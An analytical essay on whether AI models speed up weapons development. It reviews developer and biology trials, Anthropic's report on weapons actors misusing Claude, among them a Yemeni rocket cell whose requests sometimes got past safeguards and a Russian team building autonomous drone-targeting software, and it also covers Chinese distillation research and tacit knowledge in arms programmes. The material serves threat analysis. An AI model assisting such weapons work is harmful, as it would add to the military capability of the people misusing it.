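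METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. But METR (2026) calls these results an unreliable signal, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR asked said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

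A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 20 hours each, and AI would cut one of them to two hours but make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 18 hours in 100, but if the developer holds back that one task, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

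Like weapons engineers, these developers have a great deal of knowledge about their own systems that a model lacks. This may be why experts gain less than one would expect from their model's scores. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Developers can test their code within minutes, so engineers who have to wait for hardware would probably gain less. But the developers were already fast programmers, and a weapons laboratory physicist who programs only occasionally could gain more from the same tool.

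METR's assessment of Anthropic was not a randomised trial, but it covers a whole organisation of experts, which makes it closer to a state programme. Over 11 weeks, METR examined performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

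If weapons programmes also doubled their pace, the average American one would take five and a half years instead of eleven. But Anthropic's product is software, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, whereas GAO's reports describe many bottlenecks in weapons programmes. The result is therefore a better guide to a state's AI and software teams than to its missile factories. It also lacks a comparison group, since there is no equivalent company that did the same work without AI.

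### Trials with novices in the laboratory

Randomised trials of physical work are harder to arrange. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

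The models may still have helped a little. In the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or doubling it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single AI model.

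The trial also shows how a reasonable sample size can turn out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An engineering trial in which almost every prototype fails would have the same problem, and measuring partial progress would help. In the biology trial, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

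Novices do much better with models when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That study and the laboratory trial used different tasks and measures, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to hands-on work. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND read what the models had told participants in the trial and found that the advice was often wrong. Missing tacit knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift.

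The trial included no experts, so its results provide little direct evidence about expert teams. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, a state laboratory would have gained more than the novices did from the same flawed models, which would support the claim about large defence industries.

The trial is more informative about weak actors, but even for them it leaves out much of the difficulty. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, chose their materials from a stocked inventory and did not have to combine their tasks into one project. A group that had to find its own building, equipment and suppliers would still have had most of its work to do when the trial's first session began.

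## Judging reports of military use

States rarely publish trials of AI in weapons work, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from AI companies, journalists, researchers and politicians. Their reports can show that people in a weapons programme use a model, but can rarely show that it makes them more capable, because they almost never include evidence of how those people would have managed without it.

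Suppose an AI company finds that an engineer at a naval shipyard used its model to write an inspection procedure for a pump in two hours. The company couldn't tell from the conversation log whether the engineer could have adapted an old procedure in three hours or whether nobody at the yard knew how to write one. It also couldn't tell whether the inspectors later rejected the procedure.

### Five questions for any report

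An analyst can still learn a good deal from such reports by asking five things.

- *Who was the actor?* A ministry, a contractor, a university researcher and a freelancer can all do military work, but they have very different industries behind them. Knowing the country does not settle this.
- *What did the model do?* Writing control software and tidying a list of suppliers both count as use, but only the first is likely to need hard reasoning.
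- *What could the actor do before?* Without an answer there is no baseline, and therefore no uplift figure.
- *Did anyone build or test hardware?* A program that has run only in simulation may be years from a fielded system, or may never lead to one.
- *Who is reporting, and what could they see?* An AI company sees conversations but not workshops. It may also have commercial or political reasons to publish some findings and not others.

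### Anthropic's six cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes six weapons-related cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

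The actors used Claude to develop weapons or military software in the first four cases below, and for procurement and intelligence in the last two. Anthropic gives no confidence levels for these attributions, so the last column is based on its wording and the evidence it provides.

| Actor | Link to a state or its industry | Type of help | Stage reached | Confidence of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
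| Cell in northern Yemen | None named | Guidance software, simulation, fault-finding | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Firm on place, silent on organisation |
| China: anti-torpedo system | Probably a defence manufacturer | Specification, proposal, parts of the control software | Documents and software | Moderate on the industry link, no specific entity |
| China: electronic warfare | Research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences | Planning software | Twelfth version of the software | Fairly high, from account data and content |
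| Russia: drone swarm | Judged freelance, with ties to a university | Control and coordination software | Simulation, and code on real circuit boards | Moderate, with unverified claims of state funding |
| Russia: procurement | Self-described manager at a Moscow design bureau | Supplier research, tenders, price lists | Quotes and orders | Moderate on the job, mixed on the customers |
| China: directed-energy weapons | Self-described defence intelligence editor | Research and briefings | Finished reports | Moderate, from the methods and the intended readers |

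The Yemeni cell is the clearest case of a model doing engineers' work. Its three programmes were a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic reports that the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

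The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude to help them find out why. Rockets fail for many reasons, and Anthropic does not name the cause, so the failure is poor evidence about the quality of the software. The test does show that the cell had a rocket and somewhere to launch it. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and says its view of the wider programme is limited.

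How much Claude helped the cell depends on what the cell would have done otherwise. If it could not have hired software engineers, Claude may have made the project possible. If it could have recruited two or three, Claude saved it some money and perhaps a few months. Part of the work was adapting freely available software, which also raises the baseline of what the cell could have done without Claude. Measuring the marginal uplift would require knowing how far the cell would have got with an open-weight model, which nobody has tested.

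Anthropic judges that the Russian drone developers were probably a small freelance team that did both civilian and military work. Of the nine accounts it linked to them, eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs. They started in mid-May 2026, so the report covers at most three and a half months of their work. In that time they used Claude to build software meant to let a group of attack drones coordinate and choose targets, including people, without a human decision. They went further than a paper design by loading some of the code onto real circuit boards connected to a simulation, but Anthropic does not report a flight.

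The two Chinese development cases look more like the work of an established industry. In one, the actor used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships from torpedoes, and had it play a hostile reviewer after each draft. The actor was seeking approval from a Chinese manufacturer, after which the system would go on to certification and testing. In the other, a researcher built about 16 software modules that estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, modelled jamming and ranked targets. Partway through, the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan.

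Anthropic doesn't report that any military unit adopted the electronic warfare software. It counted how often the researcher mentioned various weapons, but warns that the counts reflect the researcher's interests, not the software's capabilities. A program of this kind is also limited by the quality of its data on enemy radars, and a state with its own signals intelligence would have better data than any public source.

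Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and the cases provide some evidence on each. The torpedo proposal went through review faster, the Russian buyer handled about 40 items per tender with little clerical help, and the Yemeni cell did work that normally requires specialists. But the cases only describe how people used Claude. None includes an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without it, or of what Claude's reasoning added.

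China and Russia have said little in response to Anthropic's report. According to *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, a Reuters summary of the cases (Baptista and Vicens, 2026), China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report, and that China wants AI developed for good and opposes smears against the country. The Russian embassy in Washington did not answer Reuters' questions.

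### What the cases mean for the claim about large industries

The list gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that states with large defence industries gain most. Five of the six cases come from such states, China and Russia, but only two of the development cases, both Chinese, probably have a link to a state's industry. The freelance Russian team was not a defence contractor, whatever its ties to a university. The only one of the four development actors to launch a weapon was in Yemen.

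The table gives only the furthest stage that Anthropic could see, so it does not establish that Yemen gained more than China. A manufacturer that builds a prototype has no need to mention it to Claude. The Yemeni cell returned to Claude because its rocket test had failed. If the rocket had flown well, Anthropic might never have learned of the launch.

The cases give some evidence of what an actor needs before a model is useful. According to Anthropic, the actors in all four development cases worked on software for weapons hardware that they already understood and could obtain. This fits the view that models help those who can build and test. But it suggests only a minimum requirement, which a handful of people with a rocket or some circuit boards met. The cases don't show that the gain keeps growing with the size of the industry.

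If AI really did help the Yemeni cell, the case also fits the levelling view, because a group with few engineers gained extra engineering help. The absolute effect may still have been small. One failed launch adds nothing to an arsenal, whereas a modest improvement to a Chinese anti-torpedo system could be installed on many ships.

The 200-page proposal in the anti-torpedo case is useful only in a state with a defence industry, where a company can approve it, an authority can certify the system and a navy can buy it. The same document would not help the Yemeni cell. If the manufacturer's approval was the bottleneck, though, a quicker proposal would not have brought the system into service any sooner.

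In the Russian procurement case, Claude helped a manager find suppliers and intermediaries for German magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen equipment for aircrew. European export controls kept the buyer from ordering some of these goods directly. Anthropic could confirm military or government customers for only some of the orders. The work was mostly clerical, so the case is weak evidence about reasoning, but it illustrates that a large defence industry may get more from a model that finds parts than from one that designs them.

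A seventh case belongs here, although Anthropic lists it under computer intrusion. A Russian-speaking group, whose activity fits public reporting on the state-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI at every stage of its operations. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the full development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's structure, parts and suppliers. Stolen know-how of this kind is most useful to someone who can manufacture the product or a countermeasure. The theft itself did not require an arms industry, but if the material reached Russian arms makers, which Anthropic does not report, any gain would have depended on their ability to manufacture from it.

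### Chinese papers on distillation

Some military researchers want their own model instead of an account with a foreign company. They can get one by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a better model. At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents on the subject, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked examples when it checked the literature.

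The best-documented example comes from a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its researchers wanted a tool to summarise software code but could not send classified code to a foreign company. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) quotes their finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

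This paper passes several of the five tests. The actor is a military unit writing under its own number, the model's role is clear, and the researchers compared their result with GPT-3.5. They did not compare it with programmers who had no such tool, so the paper shows that distillation worked but not that the unit's programming improved. The unit's identity is also uncertain. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because all unit numbers beginning with 96 do.

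The number of papers that mention "distillation" is a poor measure of how much Chinese weapons research draws on American models, because the word has two meanings. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Engineers have long used it to shrink a large model to fit on a small device. Today the word often means using one model to generate training data for another.

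Two of the most clearly military examples in the review seem to be of the older kind. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video on board when communications fail. A group at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on field equipment in a simulated operation at sea. As AsiaOne describes them, neither project took anything from an American model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, did use Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data, but the data was for a program that sorts social media posts.

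Cheung argues that reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, since a model's intermediate steps are expensive to develop and a smaller model can learn from them. An early example is a project by Xidian University and a laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the result. They reported a great improvement. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku came out before o1-preview and are not reasoning models in the current sense. The papers are better evidence of an intention to copy reasoning than of what copied reasoning has done for a weapon.

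Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so the papers describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024. He treats them as showing the minimum of Chinese capabilities, and secret projects would not appear in journals at all. But academics have reasons to play up the military value of their work, especially when they need funding, and a use proposed in a paper is often only a proposal. Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models is important to Chinese AI but not decisive.

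In September, three US security agencies made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies had carried out distillation on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials also argue that American companies do the same. Moonshot denied that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credited its own innovations. China's foreign ministry, the PLA and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the papers, while Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

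Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes by examining a model. In a test that Cheung cites, researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to say its name was Claude. One would expect this from a model trained on Claude's answers, but it could also happen with a model trained on ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of chatbot text.

### Chinese models on military networks

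By 2026 the Chinese military could download a Chinese open-weight model and get much of what its researchers had wanted from distillation. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on such models. It mainly covers American companies that use them, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but the investigators also reviewed Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives details of five purchasing notices.

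| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use and adaptation on an office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Developing software and AI agents without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Attack exercises on a training network |

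A purchasing notice is good evidence of what a buyer wants, but it doesn't show that a supplier delivered the system, that anyone used it or that it worked. According to IANS, the committees named no real military operation that involved DeepSeek. None of the five notices is about designing a weapon, although the software in the May notice could serve almost any purpose.

The notices show that Chinese military buyers want several models and want to run them privately. Such a buyer would lose little if an American company closed its accounts. But it would have to use open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones, and it would need enough computers to run them.

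Other reports describe military uses that have little to do with engineering. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that a Chinese company and the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan have worked on a system that runs on DeepSeek. This matters for other reasons, but it is not evidence that reasoning models speed up weapons development.

The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. As IANS notes, the committees did not report what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to buy a product, ask for a new one or give a warning about security.

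The chairmen who signed the report are Republicans, and the press release for it, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes clear that they want to restrict Chinese models and build up American competitors. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they drew partly on classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. Readers can't check that material. The purchasing notices are more reliable evidence because they come from the buyer and were not written to influence Congress.

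IANS's account includes no reply from the Chinese military or the Chinese AI companies. The Associated Press reported in *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) that China had already defended DeepSeek in October, after the US government banned the company's products from federal civilian agencies.

### What an AI company can't see

An AI company can report only on people who use its own models, and only on those it catches. The number of cases it publishes about any kind of actor is roughly

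cases = teams × share using its models × share detected × share published

Suppose 60 weapons teams in states with large defence industries use AI, and 20 teams elsewhere do. Most teams in the first group run models on their own networks, so only six use a particular AI company's service, compared with 16 in the second group. If the company detects half of these teams in each group and publishes every case, its report will have three cases from states with large defence industries and eight from elsewhere. A reader might conclude that AI mostly helps weaker actors, although three quarters of the teams using it are in states with large defence industries.

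These figures are invented, and the real bias could be larger, smaller or in the other direction, since a weak actor can download an open-weight model too. But the sources give good reasons to think that capable states' use of AI models is hard to see. The PLA unit with the code-summary tool considered outside models unsuitable for secrets. In Anthropic's electronic warfare case, the researcher ran a private model alongside Claude and connected the software to the private model, so Anthropic saw only the part of the work that passed through its own service. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry use a mixture of foreign and domestic models, both open and proprietary.

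None of the six cases involves the United States, which has the world's largest defence industry. Its nuclear weapons laboratories run OpenAI's models on a classified network under an agreement with the company. A report on the misuse of Claude would not cover this use, however much the laboratories gained from it. This is the largest gap in the evidence for any claim about which states benefit most.

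The share of cases a company detects also varies with the type of work. Anthropic found the Russian procurement particularly difficult to spot because each request for a quote or a tender looked ordinary. Large defence industries produce a great deal of ordinary paperwork, so a provider may notice a missile project in Yemen more easily than the many small uses of a model that save time in a contractor's offices.

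Banning an account doesn't undo what the actor has already gained. The Yemeni cell had built a set of simulation tools that work offline, without Claude. After the ban, Anthropic would learn nothing more about the project from its own records, so a lack of new activity would not mean that the cell had stopped.

Attribution is difficult for similar reasons. A company sees account details, the content of requests and what users write about themselves, which is sometimes false. The person behind the anti-torpedo proposal claimed to represent an American defence supplier, but Anthropic thinks they were associated with a Chinese one. The Russian drone team claimed funding from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes. That may be true, but a freelance team looking for its next contract has a reason to exaggerate. Baptista and Vicens point out that Anthropic did not say whether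 the Yemeni cell belonged to the Houthis, who control most of the north of the country. If it did, it may have had access to the movement's stores and workshops, which would make its success in getting a rocket to the launch site less surprising.

Anthropic also has a policy interest in these cases. Two days after it published the threat report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and cases about Chinese weapons researchers support his argument. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Anthropic's interest is a reason to seek confirmation of the cases rather than dismiss them. Some details also count in the company's favour. It reported that its safeguards had failed to block some of the Yemeni cell's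 requests, and it declined to call the Russian team a state operation, although that claim would have drawn more attention.

Confirmation would have to come from outside the chat records. Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally studied weapons programmes by examining captured or crashed hardware. Anthropic has shared information about the Yemeni cell with public and private partners. If investigators recovered a rocket from the area and found software on board that matched the cell's code, they would know the code had been installed in a weapon. They could also see how well the rest of the rocket was made, which no AI company can tell from a conversation.

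## Checking whether an actor can build, test and field a design

An analyst can't tell from a design alone whether the actor could build it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country would need for a nuclear weapon, and much of the list is physical or organisational: the nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, somewhere to build and test, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A model might do some of the work of the physicists and chemists on the list, but the rest has to come from elsewhere.

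### What a model cannot supply

Other weapons and many civilian products have similar requirements. A workshop with a perfect drawing of an industrial pump would still need everything in this table to make a hundred good ones.

| Requirement | Why the drawing is not enough | What an analyst can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | It names an alloy, but somebody has to make or sell it | Suppliers, stocks, export controls |
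| Precision production | The shaft has to fit its bearing very closely | Machine tools, and parts already made with them |
| Instruments | Workers can't correct an error they can't measure | Measuring equipment and people who calibrate it |
| Test sites | The pump may leak only at full pressure | Test stands and records of earlier tests |
| Quality control | The hundredth pump has to be as good as the first | Inspection records and rejection rates |
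| Practised workers | An experienced welder notices a bad joint before it fails | Years of similar work, staff turnover |
| Organisation | The motor's designers have to hear when the shaft changes | Finished projects of a similar size |

A model can help with parts of this work. It might suggest a substitute for an alloy or draft an inspection plan, but someone still has to deliver the substitute, and the inspectors still need gauges.

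Quality control gets harder very quickly as a product becomes more complex. If a device has *n* parts that must all work, and each works with probability *r* regardless of the others, the chance that the whole device works is

R = rⁿ

If a device needs all 50 of its parts to work and each is 99% reliable, it works about 61% of the time, which may be good enough if it is cheap. With 1,000 such parts, it would almost never work. For the larger device to be 99% reliable, each part would have to be 99.999% reliable. Real designers add backups, and many faults are harmless, but this calculation explains why a workshop that makes decent simple products can fail completely at complicated ones.

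### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into that form, and perhaps cannot. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives these definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, sociologists who studied how much nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. That dependence matters for AI because a language model learns from what people have written down or recorded.

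MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb. The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* presents three kinds of evidence: the history of the first bomb, interviews with designers, and the experience of countries that later tried to build their own.

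The physicists who planned the first bomb expected the practical side to be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. One reason was a decision to purify plutonium on site, but MacKenzie puts more weight on engineering tasks that had looked simple. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill mattered as much as nuclear physics.

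Decades later, American designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and still relied on judgement. They told the two sociologists that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70. One designer had tried and failed to put designers' knowledge into a classified textbook. Production needed judgement too. Factories kept finding small scratches on parts, and each month designers at Lawrence Livermore had to decide whether they mattered in 150 to 200 cases for each type of weapon.

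The third kind of evidence is the most relevant to AI because several countries began with much explicit knowledge. The dates below come from MacKenzie.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
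| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and equipment |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Uncertain |

The Soviet Union had a diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. Although Stalin gave the project very high priority, making the copy took slightly longer than making the original. The scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, had to explain why he wanted as many as 70 people to staff the design centre, and he eventually needed many times that number.

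Britain had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, and they helped write a working manual from memory. Britain first planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The team meant to copy the American bomb but ended up changing its design.

Iraq had plenty of money and computing power when it began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, but it still had no weapon by 1991. The Iraqis had thoroughly searched the open literature, obtained relevant software and bought specialised machines from companies in at least seven countries. An Israeli air raid that destroyed their main reactor project in 1981 explains some of the delay, but MacKenzie also cites the judgement that the programme's greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

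We can't infer from these histories how long a design takes. Most of the programmes also had to produce nuclear material, which is a huge industrial task, and they differed in funding and urgency. Some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, so those designers had a reason to stress that judgement can't replace tests. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs, which three of the four countries that followed the United States made faster than it had. MacKenzie accepts all this, and does not rule out that a crude weapon might require less skill than the sophisticated ones the interviewees had built.

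Designing a weapon on paper may be easier than building, testing and fielding it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but they did not have to find material, make parts or test anything. A model that helps with such a task is helping with something newcomers could already do.

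The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also moves over time. Computers now do calculations that once took a roomful of people, and machine tools do some of the work that once required a machinist's skill. Reasoning models may continue this process, but only where somebody has recorded the skill in a form the models can use. For secret weapons work, the states that already have the weapons hold most of those records.

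### Copying a fighter from stolen plans

Nuclear weapons are unusual, so the argument needs evidence from other weapons. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli look at warships and aircraft. Scholars of international relations generally assume that a rising state benefits from coming late, because it can use research that others have paid for. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that this advantage has largely gone, despite globalisation and better communications.

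Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's naval race with Britain between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. China should have had the easier job, because it received massive foreign investment, traded on an unprecedented scale and stole designs through computer intrusion. In an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*), they explain why the designs were not enough. Stolen plans may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions the thief can't understand. They may not describe how to produce a material or how to fit the parts together. Even a perfect component can corrode because of the metal next to it.

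Very small faults can be fatal. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis say that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They add that China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China could have solved many problems in the seven years since, so this is better evidence that learning to build such engines takes a long time than that China's are still bad.

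The Gillis said that engineers and managers in the defence business largely agreed with them, while many political scientists objected that a sufficiently determined state could still copy advanced weapons. The Gillis answer that determination cannot give workers twenty years of experience in five years. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) argues that governments would have little need for export controls if technology were as hard to copy as the Gillis believe, and that the controls may explain part of China's lag. It also points out that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a state can get an advanced weapon without copying it.

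Both points are fair, and the second is important for states with little industry. The Gillis' view of drones is also out of date. They told Gady in 2019 that earlier predictions of cheap drones and drone wars looked "surreal", since reliable drones were hard to develop, vulnerable to basic countermeasures and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Drones are now central to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Gillis were thinking mostly of sophisticated military aircraft, and their argument is much stronger for those than for small drones that users expect to lose.

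Like a stolen plan, a reasoning model supplies explicit knowledge, but it can also answer questions. A Chinese engineer who found a baffling instruction in an American document in 2010 had nobody to ask. A model could suggest what the instruction was for and how to adapt it to the engineer's own machines. The suggestion might be wrong, and the engineer would have to make the part to find out. So a model probably makes copying somewhat easier, most of all for people who can make and test the part.

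### Weapons made from commercial parts

An actor can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing a simpler weapon. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026). Most are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from their cameras, and most of the expendable ones cost less than $1,000.

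Copying a weapon can be quick when the original is simple. SpektreWorks, an American company that may have as few as fifteen employees, reverse engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its version was flying in combat less than a year later. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that copying takes a large industry, but it fits the reliability formula because a Shahed has far fewer critical parts than a stealth fighter, carries no pilot, and is cheap enough that the user can accept some failures.

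AI can greatly improve such weapons. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, although their strikes remain imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Suppose a drone costs $700 without the module. If 15% of drones reach their targets, each arrival costs $4,667. With the module, the drone costs $1,000, and if 75% reach their targets, each arrival costs $1,333. Anyone able to buy the drone and the module could get that improvement.

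The modules do not run reasoning models, which are far too slow for a small drone in flight. A reasoning model could help programmers write software for such modules, as in Anthropic's simulated tests, but the estimate does not measure how much it would help.

Many of the commercial parts come from China, whose companies hold over 80% of the world drone market. Ukraine has tried for years to stop using Chinese components but has not fully succeeded. US rules restrict the use of these components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States 100 times more expensive. An actor with a workshop and a supplier can make useful drones in small numbers, but making millions a year, as Russia and Ukraine each do, requires a dedicated industry.

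This objection applies to small drones, simple long-range attack drones and other weapons whose difficult parts are on general sale, but not to modern fighters, submarines or nuclear weapons, because nobody sells their hardest parts on the open market.

### Help with purchasing, manufacturing and fault-finding

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year asking specialists, through a survey, interviews and a workshop, how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US defence department's threat reduction agency funded the work. The specialists thought AI could help with tasks beyond design, including finding suppliers, manufacturing components and maintaining equipment, especially in combination with 3D printing.

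They did not expect this to enable new actors to acquire nuclear weapons. AI cannot produce the nuclear material, and they thought it would not reduce a programme's overall cost or risk much. They expected the most capable states to gain the most, because those states have the experts and secret data that a specialised system would need. Several said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

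The study's finding supports the claim about large defence industries, but it rests on specialists' opinions and predates the models of 2026. A model that gives good advice and can analyse photographs of a failed part may help a beginner more than the specialists expected.

Lacking an industry matters least for purchasing. In Anthropic's Russian case, a model handled suppliers and tenders for someone whose industry could use the goods. An actor without such an industry could end up like Iraq, which was very good at buying machines but lacked people who could get the results it needed from them.

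In manufacturing, the benefit depends on having a production line. If a model helps raise the share of good parts from 80% to 90%, a factory that makes 1,000 parts a month gains 100 good parts, while a workshop that makes ten a month gains one. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce because it uses codified instructions and standard equipment, but that it can't produce a whole engine or radar.

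Reasoning models are more promising for finding faults, at least in software. Writing in War on the Rocks, the Gillis consider a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, which they call relatively small. Modern fighters have millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. The Gillis thought there was no shortcut for finding and fixing them, but reasoning models may now be one. If a model caught nine in ten, 590 would remain per million lines, and engineers would have far fewer to find in flight tests.

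Hardware faults are different, because somebody has to measure the part first. After the failed rocket test in Yemen, Claude could discuss only what the cell had recorded or noticed. A state test range would have had more instruments on the rocket and a better chance of recovering the pieces.

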